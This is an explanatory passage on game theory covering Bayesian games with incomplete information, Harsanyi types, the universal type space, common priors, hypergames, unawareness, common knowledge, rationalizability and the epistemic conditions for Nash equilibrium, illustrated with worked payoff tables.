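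Heymann and colleagues prove both halves of Kuhn's theorem for games in this form, including those with a continuous range of actions. The form also allows for games that no tree can represent. In one, Alice, Bob and Carol sit at a round table with their eyes closed, and each reaches to the left with the left hand or to the right with the right hand. When two people's hands meet, the third hears a clap and can use that information to choose. Every set of strategies leads to exactly one outcome. For example, if all three follow the rule "right if I hear a clap, left if I don't", they all reach left and no hands meet. Yet the game can't start, because each player has to wait to find out whether the other two have clapped. Witsenhausen gave conditions on the players' information that rule out such games by guaranteeing that somebody can always move next.

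## What if the players do not know which game they are in?

Bridge players know the rules and the scoring but not one another's cards. They have imperfect information, because they don't know all the earlier moves (the deal counts as a move by Nature). Holzman, in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, contrasts them with auction bidders who call out rising bids one at a time. Every bidder has heard all the earlier bids, but usually has only a rough idea of what the item is worth to the others. The bidders have incomplete information, because those values determine the others' payoffs, which are part of the description of the game.

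### Four distinctions

Rasmusen (2009) classifies the information in a game by four properties:

- It is perfect if every player always knows exactly which point of the game tree play has reached.
- It is certain if Nature makes no move after a player has moved.
- It is symmetric if no player, when moving or at the end of the game, knows something that another player doesn't.
- It is complete if Nature doesn't move first, or if everyone sees its first move.

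He asks his students to classify some odd versions of poker. If the players bet in turn and in the open, the answers are:

| | Perfect | Certain | Symmetric | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cards face up | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All cards face up, with one more each, also face up, after the betting | yes | no | yes | yes |
| All cards face up, but each player then secretly discards one | no | yes | no | yes |
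| All cards face down, and nobody may look | no | yes | yes | no |
| All cards face down, but players may look at their own | no | yes | no | no |

These labels depend partly on how the modeller draws the tree. If Nature moves last, the Dry Cleaners Game has perfect and complete information but is uncertain. If Nature moves first and neither firm sees the result, the game is certain, but its information is imperfect and incomplete. In both trees, the firms know the same amount about the economy and have the same expected payoffs.

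Economists commonly use Rasmusen's definition of completeness. In the older sense, information is complete if all the players know the rules of the game. Rasmusen considers this meaningless, because a game isn't properly defined until the modeller has specified what the players know. Holzman makes the older sense more exact by requiring the description of the game to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Bridge therefore has complete information for Holzman but not for Rasmusen, since Nature deals the cards first and nobody sees them all. From here on, "complete" has Holzman's meaning.

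### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on firm 2's price, which depends on firm 2's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about those costs. But firm 2's price also depends on what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, so firm 1 needs a belief about that belief. It then needs a belief about what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and so on without end.

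Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, blamed this regress for the lack of progress on such games. With more than two players, the number of beliefs also grows at each level. Each of n players needs n − 1 beliefs about the others' payoffs and (n − 1)² beliefs about those beliefs. With ten firms, each firm needs 9 beliefs at the first level, 81 at the second and 729 at the third.

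Harsanyi avoided the regress by collecting everything a player privately knows, including beliefs about the others, into a single item called the player's type. In his model, Nature begins the game by drawing a type for every player from a probability distribution they all know, and each player learns only their own type. The players know the rules of this larger game but not the full result of Nature's chance move, so the game has complete but imperfect information, and information sets can represent what each player doesn't know.

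For example, suppose each firm's costs are either low or high, and Nature draws them with these probabilities:

| | Firm 2: low costs | Firm 2: high costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: low costs** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Firm 1: high costs** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If firm 1 learns that its own costs are low, it believes that firm 2's costs are also low with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Firm 1 can also work out what firm 2 believes. If firm 2's costs are low, it thinks the probability that firm 1's costs are low is 0.8, and if firm 2's costs are high, it thinks that probability is 0.2. So firm 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that firm 2 puts the probability at 0.8 and a 20% chance that firm 2 puts it at 0.2. We can calculate beliefs of any order in this way from the same four numbers.

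In symbols, a Bayesian game is (N, (Aᵢ), (Tᵢ), p, (uᵢ)). The new parts are a set Tᵢ of types for each player and a prior p, which gives a probability to every profile of types. The payoff functions also change, since uᵢ now depends on the types as well as the actions. A player of type tᵢ assigns the others' types the probabilities

p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / p(tᵢ),

and a strategy is a function that gives an action for each of the player's possible types. Osborne uses a slightly more general definition, with a set of states and a signal that each player receives in each state. The signal a player receives is the player's type. His definition also lets the players have different priors.

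A firm with low costs needs a plan for what it would do with high costs, because the other firm doesn't know which costs it has. Harsanyi conceded that it is unrealistic for players to choose a plan before they know their own type, and reported an alternative suggested by the economist Reinhard Selten. In Selten's version, every type is a separate player who chooses one action, and a lottery then decides which of them take part. The pricing game would have four players instead of two. Osborne defines equilibrium in this way, so each type's action must be a best response to the actions of the other players' types. The two versions have the same equilibria if every type has a positive probability, because a plan that maximizes a player's average payoff over its types must also maximize each type's payoff.

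### Meeting or avoiding

Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, adapts his concert example to this case. Two people each choose Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S). Player 1 wants to go with player 2 and prefers Bach. She thinks player 2 is equally likely to want to meet her or avoid her, while player 2 knows which it is.

| Player 2 wants to meet (½) | Player 2: B | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
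| **Player 1: S** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

| Player 2 wants to avoid (½) | Player 2: B | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: B** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1: S** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 has one type and two strategies. Player 2 has two types and so 2 × 2 = 4 strategies. Averaging over the two types gives an ordinary payoff table:

| | Always B | B if meet, S if avoid | S if meet, B if avoid | Always S |
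|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **S** | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

In the second column, for example, player 1 gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 from B and ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ from S, so B is her best response to "B if meet, S if avoid". That strategy is also player 2's best response to B, because each type gets the outcome it prefers. These two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, the only one in pure strategies. If player 1 chose S, player 2 would respond with "S if meet, B if avoid", and player 1 would then do better with B.

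The game also has two mixed equilibria, and finding them is an exercise in Université Paris 1's *Bayesian Games* (2025). In one, player 1 chooses B with probability 2/3, the type who wants to meet her also chooses B with probability 2/3, and the type who wants to avoid her chooses S. In the other, player 1 chooses B with probability 1/3, the type who wants to meet her chooses S, and the type who wants to avoid her chooses B with probability 2/3. Player 1's expected payoff is 2/3 in both, compared with 1 in the pure equilibrium.

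The prior affects the result too. If player 2 wants to meet with probability r, player 1 expects 2r from choosing B in the pure equilibrium and would expect 1 − r from switching to S, so the equilibrium exists only if r is at least 1/3. If r is 2/3 or more, there is a second pure equilibrium in which player 1 chooses S. When r is 1, the game is the original concert game, which has two pure equilibria.

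### Doubt about what the other player knows

Types can also represent doubt about another player's knowledge, and even a little doubt can have a large effect. In another of Osborne's examples, two players each choose L or R, and there are three possible states, α, β and γ. In states β and γ, both players get 2 if they both choose L, 1 if they both choose R, and 0 if they differ. The payoffs in state α are the same, except that player 1 gets 3 by choosing R when player 2 chooses L.

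Player 1 can recognise state α but can't tell β from γ. Player 2 can recognise γ but can't tell α from β. A player who is unsure gives a probability of 3/4 to the state that comes first in the alphabet. (A common prior of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 for α, β and γ produces these beliefs.)

In state γ, each player knows what the other wants. If that were common knowledge, both choosing L would be an equilibrium. But player 1 thinks that the state may be β, in which case player 2 would think it was probably α, where R strictly dominates L for player 1. The reasoning then runs as follows:

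- In α, player 1 chooses R.
- Player 2, when unsure between α and β, therefore gets at least ¾ × 1 = 0.75 from R and at most ¼ × 2 = 0.5 from L, so player 2 chooses R.
- Player 1, when unsure between β and γ, faces the same numbers and chooses R.
- In γ, player 2 knows that player 1 will choose R and does the same.

In the only equilibrium, both players always choose R, so in γ they each get 1 instead of 2. Osborne points out that adding states to the chain can make the gap in their knowledge as small as we like without changing this result.

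### Turning other doubts into doubts about payoffs

A Bayesian game allows doubt about payoffs but keeps the players and their available actions fixed. Harsanyi argued that this is general enough. He listed three things a player might not know about the normal form: the outcome of each strategy profile, how much the players like each outcome, and which strategies the players have. The first two are doubts about payoffs, because a payoff function combines them.

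Harsanyi handled doubt about which strategies a player has by assuming that the player has every strategy anyone thinks they might have. If one of these is in fact unavailable, the modeller gives it a payoff so low that the player would never use it. *Bayesian Games* (Endriss, 2024) gives an example in which Rowena doesn't know whether Colin can take an action called M. She can assume that he can, but that M may give him −100 whatever she does. His other payoffs are between 2 and 8, so if M does give him −100, a rational Colin will avoid it as surely as if he couldn't choose it. The two cases differ if players make mistakes, because Colin could choose M by accident if it were available.

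In Harsanyi's military example, one side doesn't know how many guns the other has, and the form this doubt takes depends on how the enemy's strategies are defined. If each strategy is to fire a certain share of the enemy's guns, the first side doesn't know how much damage each strategy would do. If each strategy is to fire a certain number of guns, it doesn't know which strategies the enemy has. A player who doesn't know whether another player has heard a piece of news is also unsure which strategies that player has, because only someone who has heard the news can make a plan that depends on it.

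According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players may also not know who else is involved in a game. A modeller can treat this similarly by listing everyone who might be involved and giving each an "absent" type whose actions affect nobody. In *Random-Player Games*, Milchtaich instead lets chance determine both the number of players and their types. This suits a market where a firm has no list of possible rivals, but it means that the set of players, N, is no longer fixed.

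### Does the list of types leave anyone out?

With two types each, the pricing firms can hold only a few of the beliefs that real firms might hold. Firm 1 might think that its rival has low costs with probability 0.6, but no type in the table has that belief. We could add a type that does, but we might then need others, and it isn't obvious that any set of types would be large enough. Harsanyi's method also seems to assume that the players already know the set of types.

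Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, dealt with this by constructing types from beliefs. With two players, the construction starts from a set S of possible payoff functions. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over S. A second-order belief is a joint distribution over S and the other player's first-order beliefs, and each later order adds another layer. A player's beliefs must agree across orders. If the first-order belief gives low costs a probability of 0.6, the second-order belief must give low costs the same total probability.

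One might expect to need yet another layer for beliefs about these infinite sequences. But a full sequence already determines a probability for every combination of a payoff function in S and a full sequence for the other player, if everyone is also certain that the other's beliefs fit together, and so on. If T is the set of all such sequences and Δ stands for "all probability distributions over", then

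T ≅ Δ(S × T),

where ≅ means that the two sides match one to one. This T is called the universal type space. Under some technical conditions on S, it includes every sequence of beliefs that the types in any smaller model could have. A modeller who uses a few types is therefore choosing a part of T, and players who aren't sure which part is right have beliefs that are in T as well. Mertens and Zamir also showed that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind, which is some comfort to anyone who has to calculate an equilibrium.

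### Should everyone start with the same prior?

Many of the sequences in T could not come from a prior that the players share. In the pricing example, suppose we keep firm 1's beliefs but let firm 2 think, whatever its own costs, that firm 1 is equally likely to have low or high costs. No shared prior fits both firms' beliefs, because one that fitted firm 2's would make the two firms' costs independent, while one that fitted firm 1's would make firm 2's costs low with probability 0.8 when firm 1's are low and 0.2 when firm 1's are high.

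Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by `Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) calls games like this inconsistent. It extends his theory to them, but advises modellers to use a consistent game unless they have a special reason not to. If the players share a common prior, Nature's lottery becomes an ordinary first move in a game tree. Otherwise they disagree about the lottery's odds, but Selten's version, which has a separate player for each type, still works.

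Rasmusen points out that a modeller who makes this assumption can't explain a war by saying that Germany thinks it has an 80% chance of beating France while France thinks Germany has only a 40% chance. The disagreement must come from private information. For example, both countries might start by giving Germany a 40% chance and agree that it rises to 80% if a German general called Schmidt is a genius. Germany then discovers that he is. If Germany seems willing to fight, France should become more worried, though it must allow for a bluff.

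Willingness to trade can reveal information in the same way. In Osborne's exchange game, two people each get a ticket for a cash prize, see only their own, and say whether they would swap. They agree on the odds of each prize. Suppose the largest prize that either would offer to swap is $60. Its owner can't get more than $60 by swapping and will probably get less, because people with small prizes are the most eager to swap. She does better by keeping her ticket, and the same argument applies to every smaller prize except the smallest. In equilibrium, only the smallest possible prizes change hands.

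Robert Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Stephen Morris disagreed in 1995. The usual axioms of rational choice require each person's own probabilities to be consistent, but they don't require two people to have the same ones. Shared experience may bring opinions together, but only if there has been enough of it.

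Faruk Gul raised a different objection in 1998. The firms have beliefs about each other's costs now, but there may never have been a time when neither knew its own costs. If so, the prior doesn't describe what anyone ever believed, and it is unclear what it means for the firms to share it. Aumann replied that the assumption of a shared prior also has a meaning for the players' present beliefs.

A bet illustrates that meaning. In the inconsistent pricing example, suppose firm 2 pays firm 1 $1 if their costs turn out to match, and firm 1 pays firm 2 $2 if they don't. Firm 1 thinks a match has a probability of 0.8, whatever its own costs, so it expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = $0.40. Firm 2 thinks a match has a probability of 0.5, so it expects to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. Both would accept the bet, and each would still accept after learning that the other had.

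This can't happen with a common prior. If each firm expected to gain whatever its type, each would also expect to gain on average over the prior, but one firm's gain is the other's loss. Morris, Yossi Feinberg and Dov Samet proved versions of the converse: if there are finitely many states and no such bet exists, some common prior fits the players' beliefs. We can therefore test for a common prior without supposing there was ever an earlier stage. This answers Gul's doubt about what the assumption means, but not Morris's doubt about whether rational people must satisfy it. Since people bet against each other on elections and horse races after hearing much the same news, a modeller needs a reason to assume a common prior in any particular case.

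### Players with different pictures of the game

Even with separate priors, the players in a Bayesian game all work with the same list of possibilities. In 1977 Peter Bennett proposed the hypergame, in which each player may have a different picture of the situation and believe it is the real one. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as H = (N, (Gᵢ)), where Gᵢ is the game as player i sees it. Each Gᵢ has its own set of players, action sets and rankings of the outcomes.

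Their example is rock-paper-scissors with a player 2 who doesn't realise that Scissors is possible. Player 2 thinks both players are choosing between Rock and Paper. Paper beats Rock and ties with Paper, while Rock ties with Rock and loses to Paper, so Paper strictly dominates Rock and player 2 chooses it. If player 1 thinks that they both see the full game and picks each action with probability 1/3, the two players break even on average. If player 1 knows that player 2 is unaware of Scissors, player 1 can choose Scissors and win every time.

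Hypergame theorists sort these cases into levels. At the first level, no player suspects that they see the game differently. At the second, at least one does, so the model has to include what each player thinks the others' games are. The third level adds what players think about those beliefs, which brings back a short version of the regress that Harsanyi avoided. Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the theory to the fall of France in 1940, when the French command had not treated a major attack through the Ardennes as a serious possibility.

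Player 1 may also be unsure what player 2 sees. In the "hypergame normal form", which Vane and Lehner introduced in 2000, one player gives a weight to each version of the game the opponent might see and averages the resulting behaviour. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that player 2 has overlooked Scissors, and a 30% chance that player 2 sees all three actions and mixes them equally. Player 1 then expects player 2 to choose Paper with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and Rock and Scissors with probability 0.1 each. Player 1's best choice is Scissors, with an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

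Predicting the result is harder when the players see the game differently. Trencsenyi and colleagues describe an equilibrium as a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in the game as each player sees it. The rock-paper-scissors example has no such profile. In player 2's game, the only equilibrium is for both to choose Paper, but in player 1's game, anyone facing Paper would switch to Scissors. The definition therefore gives no prediction in a case where the misperception matters most. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that use hypergames, in fields such as cybersecurity and robotics, and found that practical applications often rely on simplified versions of the theory.

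### Possibilities that never crossed a player's mind

Harsanyi's treatment of unavailable actions works only if every player has thought of the action, since players can't assign a ruinous payoff to something that has never occurred to them. Being unaware of an action also differs from giving it a probability of zero. A player who gives Scissors a probability of zero is certain that nobody will play it and would bet against it at any odds, while a player who has never thought of Scissors has no opinion about it. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that, under some natural conditions, a model with a single standard set of states can't represent this kind of unawareness.

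Suppose OldCleaner, after seeing NewCleaner enter, could hire away its manager instead of choosing between a low and a high price. This would give NewCleaner −50 and OldCleaner 100. NewCleaner hasn't thought of this, so it expects OldCleaner to charge the high price, which would give NewCleaner 82. It enters, OldCleaner hires the manager because 100 is more than 82, and NewCleaner loses 50.

OldCleaner would do better still by mentioning the possibility beforehand. NewCleaner would then see that entry leads to a loss and stay out, which is worth 282 to OldCleaner. This news adds a branch to NewCleaner's tree that NewCleaner could not have planned for, whereas news in a Bayesian game changes the probabilities of possibilities that the players have already listed.

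Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo represent such situations with a set of games, one game in the set that describes what is really possible, and a function F. At every point where a player moves, F gives the game that the player believes they are playing and their information set in it. F gives NewCleaner the tree without the manager before OldCleaner speaks, and the full tree afterwards. A hypergame also gives each player a separate game, but F lets that game change during play. F also specifies what a player thinks others are aware of at each point.

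Each strategy must now specify what a player does in a particular game, because NewCleaner can plan only for the tree it sees. Halpern and Rêgo call a profile of such strategies a generalized Nash equilibrium if each is a best response within the game its player believes is being played. They proved that the games they study always have one. In the example, NewCleaner's plan to enter is a best response to the high price it expects in the smaller tree, and OldCleaner's plan to take the manager is a best response to entry in the larger tree.

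People can also suspect that they have missed something without knowing what it is. NewCleaner might reason that a firm with twenty years in the town must have some trick that NewCleaner hasn't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo model this by adding a "virtual move" to NewCleaner's tree that stands for the unknown trick. NewCleaner still has to guess the payoff to assign to that move.

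## What must the players know about the game and about one another?

Standard game theory assumes that the players think of every possible move. Luce and Raiffa also assume that every player knows the whole game, including everybody's payoffs, and tries to maximise expected utility. The tuple (N, (Aᵢ), (uᵢ)) does not include these last two assumptions, so it would be the same if the players knew nothing and chose at random.

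Luce and Raiffa call the knowledge assumption "a serious idealization" and say that real situations rarely meet it. They keep it for several reasons. People can use the theory to work out what they ought to find out before they decide. The assumption seems less demanding for a game in normal form than for a full game tree. Later theorists might also weaken it, for example by letting players misjudge one another's utilities.

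For some purposes, however, the assumption is too weak. Two people can both know the table and maximise, yet have no idea what the other will do, because neither knows that the other knows the table or maximises.

### One table, three rounds

Row and Column play this game, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column: L | Column: M | Column: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: U** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
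| **Row: D** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Column does better with M than with R whatever Row does, since M gives him 2 rather than 1 against U, and 1 rather than 0 against D. If Column maximises his payoff, he will not choose R.

U is Row's better choice against L and M, but D is better against R. If Row knows Column's payoffs and knows that he maximises them, she can rule out R. U then strictly dominates D, so she chooses U.

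Column does best with L if Row plays D, for a payoff of 3, and with M if Row plays U, for a payoff of 2. He can rule out D if he knows that Row maximises her payoff, that she knows his payoffs, and that she knows he maximises his. He then chooses M, and the result is (U, M).

Luce and Raiffa's two assumptions justify only the first of these deletions. Each later round requires another layer of knowledge about knowledge, and a larger table may need many more rounds. Game theorists therefore usually assume that the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, which provides enough layers for a table of any size. (How many layers real people manage is a question for experiments.)

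The players in this table don't need to be certain of each other's choices. If Row thinks Column will choose R with probability r, her expected payoff is 1 − r from U and 2r from D, so she prefers U as long as r is below 1/3. If Column thinks Row will choose D with probability d, his expected payoff is 2 − d from M and 3d from L, so he prefers M as long as d is below 1/2.

### What makes knowledge common

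Suppose every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each thinks nobody else knows. In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the students have mutual knowledge, which means only that each of them knows the fact. If one student then says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

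It may seem that nobody could have infinitely many pieces of knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969), started from a public event that generates them. A fact is common knowledge in a group, on his definition, if some state of affairs meets three conditions:

- Everyone in the group has reason to believe that it holds.
- It indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that it holds.
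- It indicates the fact to everyone.

The student's remark meets all three. Everyone heard it, everyone could tell that the others heard it, and it was about the instructor being late. If the students also have reason to think that they all draw the same conclusions from what they hear, each can work out as many layers as they need without thinking through the whole series.

Aumann gave a mathematical definition in 1976. He starts with a set of possible states of the world and divides it, for each player, into blocks of states that the player cannot tell apart. An event E is a set of states, and player i knows E at a state if E contains the whole of i's block there. If Kᵢ(E) is the set of states where player i knows E, and K(E) is the set where every player knows it, then

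CK(E) = E ∩ K(E) ∩ K(K(E)) ∩ K(K(K(E))) ∩ …

is the set of states where E is common knowledge. (The sign ∩ means "and".)

For example, suppose a card carries a number from 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob learns whether it is 1, in {2, 3}, or 4. Let E be the event that the number is not 4.

| | States where it is true |
|---|---|
| E: the number is not 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
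| Both know E | 1, 2 |
| Both know that both know E | 1 |
| One more layer | none |

If the card is a 1, Ann and Bob both know that it isn't a 4, and both know that they both know. But Ann thinks it might be a 2. If it were a 2, Bob would think it might be a 3, and if it were a 3, Ann would think it might be a 4. Their overlapping blocks link all four numbers in a chain, so E is not common knowledge at any of them. In general, an event is common knowledge at a state if it holds at every state that such a chain can reach from there.

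Announcing a fact that everyone already knows can change what people do. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published an early version of the following puzzle in 1953. After a picnic, some diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face but their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly, waiting for the messy diners to wipe their faces.

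Suppose only Ann and Bob are messy. Each can see the other, so both already knew before the announcement that somebody was messy. But Ann thought her own face might be clean, in which case Bob would see only clean faces. After the announcement, she can reason that if her face were clean, Bob would know he was the messy one and would wipe his face at the first ring. He doesn't, so she wipes hers at the second, and he does the same for the same reason. With k messy diners, all of them wipe their faces at the kth ring. Without the announcement, nobody would learn anything, however many times the bell rang.

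### What common belief in rationality rules out

The procedure used on Row and Column's table applies to any finite game. Let Sᵢ⁰ be the set of all player i's strategies. At each round, Sᵢᵏ⁺¹ contains the strategies in Sᵢᵏ that no pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates when the other players use only strategies that have survived so far. The procedure stops when nothing is left to delete. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result, because a strictly dominated strategy stays dominated when the other players lose options.

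In 1984 B. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently asked which strategies rational players could choose if their rationality were common knowledge, and called these strategies rationalizable. Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang, and Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, proved formal versions of the answer in the late 1980s. If every player is rational and there is common belief in rationality, where believing something means giving it probability 1, then every player chooses a strategy that survives the procedure. Conversely, such a player could choose any surviving strategy.

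The proof uses the fact that a strategy is a best response to some belief about the other players exactly when no strategy, pure or mixed, strictly dominates it. A rational player therefore chooses from Sᵢ¹. A player who also believes that the others are rational assigns probability 1 to them choosing from their own first-round sets, and so chooses from Sᵢ². Each further level of belief about rationality justifies one more round of elimination.

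The argument assumes that players don't think their own choice affects what the others do. If a suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma were convinced that the other would do whatever she did, she would compare a payoff of 2 for mutual silence with 1 for mutual finking, and would stay quiet.

With three or more players, the result also depends on whether a player can believe that the others' choices are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Charles chooses x, y or z, while Ann chooses u or d and Bob chooses l or r. Charles's payoffs are:

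| | u, l | u, r | d, l | d, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **y** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **z** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If Charles thinks that (u, l) and (d, r) are equally likely and are the only possibilities, y is worth 2, while x and z are worth 1.5 each. Nothing dominates y, so it survives. But y is never a best response if he thinks Ann and Bob choose independently. If he gives u probability α, the better of x and z is worth 3 times the larger of α and 1 − α, while y is worth at most 2 times the larger of α and 1 − α. Bernheim and Pearce required independent beliefs, so they would exclude y. That seems too strict, because Charles may think that Ann and Bob have read the same newspaper, even if they never spoke.

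Common belief in rationality often rules out very few actions. In the concert game it rules out none, since each concert is a best response to the belief that the other person will be there. It therefore does not guarantee that the players will reach a Nash equilibrium.

### When the order of deletion matters

One strategy weakly dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. It is tempting to delete weakly dominated strategies too, but the result can then depend on where one starts. Rasmusen shows this with what he calls the Iteration Path Game:

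| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 2, 12 | 1, 10 | 1, 12 |
| **r2** | 0, 12 | 0, 10 | 0, 11 |
| **r3** | 0, 12 | 1, 10 | 0, 13 |

Suppose we first delete r3, which r1 weakly dominates. Column then gets the same payoff from c1 and c3 against r1, but gets 12 from c1 and 11 from c3 against r2, so we delete c3. Next we delete c2 and then r2, which leaves (r1, c1).

Suppose instead that we delete r2 first and then c2. Against r1, c1 and c3 still give Column the same payoff, but against r3, c3 gives Column 13 and c1 gives 12, so this time we delete c1. We then delete r3, which leaves (r1, c3). Row gets 2 under the first order of deletion and 1 under the second.

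Deleting only strictly dominated strategies leaves both (r1, c1) and (r1, c3). Column is indifferent between them, and deleting weakly dominated strategies leaves just one only because of the order we used. If we delete every weakly dominated strategy of both players in each round, both profiles survive. Theorists who use weak dominance usually follow this rule, which ensures that the surviving set doesn't depend on the order of deletion but doesn't explain why players would reason that way.

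The usual reason to avoid a weakly dominated strategy is caution, since the other player might do anything. But repeated deletion requires players to be sure that the others won't do certain things. The economist Larry Samuelson used this game in 1992 to show the conflict:

| | Bob: l | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: u** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: d** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

For Ann, u weakly dominates d. If Bob rules out d, he chooses l. But if Ann is certain that he will choose l, then u and d are equally good for her, and Bob no longer has a reason to rule out d.

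One solution is to let Bob treat d as infinitely less likely than u without ruling it out. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, does this with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. Bob gives d an infinitesimal probability, so d can break a tie but never outweigh an ordinary difference in payoffs. De Vito applies this to games with moves in sequence and shows that the strategies cautious players can use are the ones that survive when all weakly dominated strategies are deleted at every round.

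### What Nash equilibrium requires

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) showed in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that much less than common knowledge is enough for Nash equilibrium. Game theorists had long assumed that equilibrium depends on common knowledge, perhaps of the players' rationality or of the equilibrium itself. In the paper, a player is rational if he maximises his expected payoff given his beliefs, and he knows something if he gives it probability 1.

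If every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition, because each player is choosing a best response to what the others actually do. The players don't need to know that anyone else is rational.

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a game like Osborne's, in which two players get 1 each if both choose B, 2 each if both choose C, and 0 if they differ. Suppose Rowena and Colin both choose B and each knows that the other will, but Rowena doesn't know that Colin knows. She thinks there is an even chance that he believes she is equally likely to choose B or C. If he did, B would be worth ½ to him and C would be worth 1, so choosing B would be irrational. She therefore thinks there is an even chance that he is irrational, even though both choosing B is an equilibrium.

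Their main theorems concern mixed equilibria, and take the probabilities in a mixed strategy to describe what the other players expect. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities she gives to the others' actions. The conjectures form a Nash equilibrium under these conditions:

| | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff functions** | everyone knows them | everyone knows them |
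| **Rationality** | everyone knows that all are rational | everyone knows that all are rational |
| **Conjectures** | everyone knows them | they are common knowledge |
| **Common prior** | not needed | needed |

The proof for two players starts with any action of Rowena's to which Colin gives positive probability. Because he knows that she is rational, and knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, that action must be a best response to her conjecture. Likewise, every action of his to which she gives positive probability must be a best response to his conjecture about her. Each conjecture is therefore a mixed strategy that uses only best responses to the other, so the two form a mixed equilibrium.

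The theorem concerns the players' conjectures, and their actual choices may not form an equilibrium. Suppose Rowena and Colin each think the other will choose B with probability 2/3. Both are then indifferent between B and C, so she may choose B while he chooses C. They get nothing, although both are rational and their conjectures form an equilibrium.

With three players, two of them may have different conjectures about the third. A common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures together rule this out, but Aumann and Brandenburger show that agreement about each player separately is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. In their example, Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies while Matt chooses between E and W. E always gives him 2, and W gives him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so W would give Matt 1.5 on average and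 he chooses E.

Now suppose everyone agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but Matt thinks the two coins will match with probability 3/4. W is then worth 2.25 to him, so he chooses it. The conjectures, the payoffs and everyone's rationality can all be common knowledge here, yet two fair coins and W are not an equilibrium. This cannot happen with a common prior. Rowena gives Colin's coin the same odds whichever side she shows, so a prior she shares with Matt must treat the coins as independent, and Matt would have to think they match with probability 1/2. Another of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples has a common prior and the same outcome, but there the conjectures are known to everyone without being common knowledge. They add that one can build similar examples with any finite number of layers of knowledge.

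Neither list includes common knowledge of rationality. The example of the concert-goers showed that it isn't sufficient, and the example of Rowena and Colin shows that it isn't necessary. In 1987 Aumann had also written that the model itself must be common knowledge for the analysis to be coherent. By 1995 he and Brandenburger no longer thought that players must have common knowledge of anything about the real world. They regarded the list of possible types as a language for describing a situation, and thought the players need not share that language.

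These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by luck. Knowing one another's conjectures is still a strong requirement. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what the salesman expects of her because she has seen his statistics on how customers bargain, but they caution against making too much of it. Customs such as driving on the right are a better source of correct expectations, but they offer little help to two strangers in a new situation. The theorems show which beliefs support an equilibrium but don't explain how people would come to hold them.

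### Equilibrium without knowing that the other is rational

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, replace assumptions about what players know with assumptions about which actions are plausible. They take a two-player game along with every smaller game that we can make by removing some of its actions. A solution concept, in their sense, selects a set of plausible actions for each player in each of these games. They impose two conditions:

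- Rationality: a single belief about the opponent makes all of a player's plausible actions best responses.
- Inheritance: if we remove only implausible actions, the plausible actions remain plausible in the smaller game.

In Matching Pennies, where player 1 wants the coins to match, heads and tails must both be plausible for both players, and both players use both actions in the mixed equilibrium. To see why, suppose that only heads is plausible for each player. By inheritance, heads must stay plausible for player 2 when we remove player 1's tails. But player 1 can then play only heads, so player 2 does better with tails, and heads is not a best response to any belief. Any other way of ruling out an action fails in the same way.

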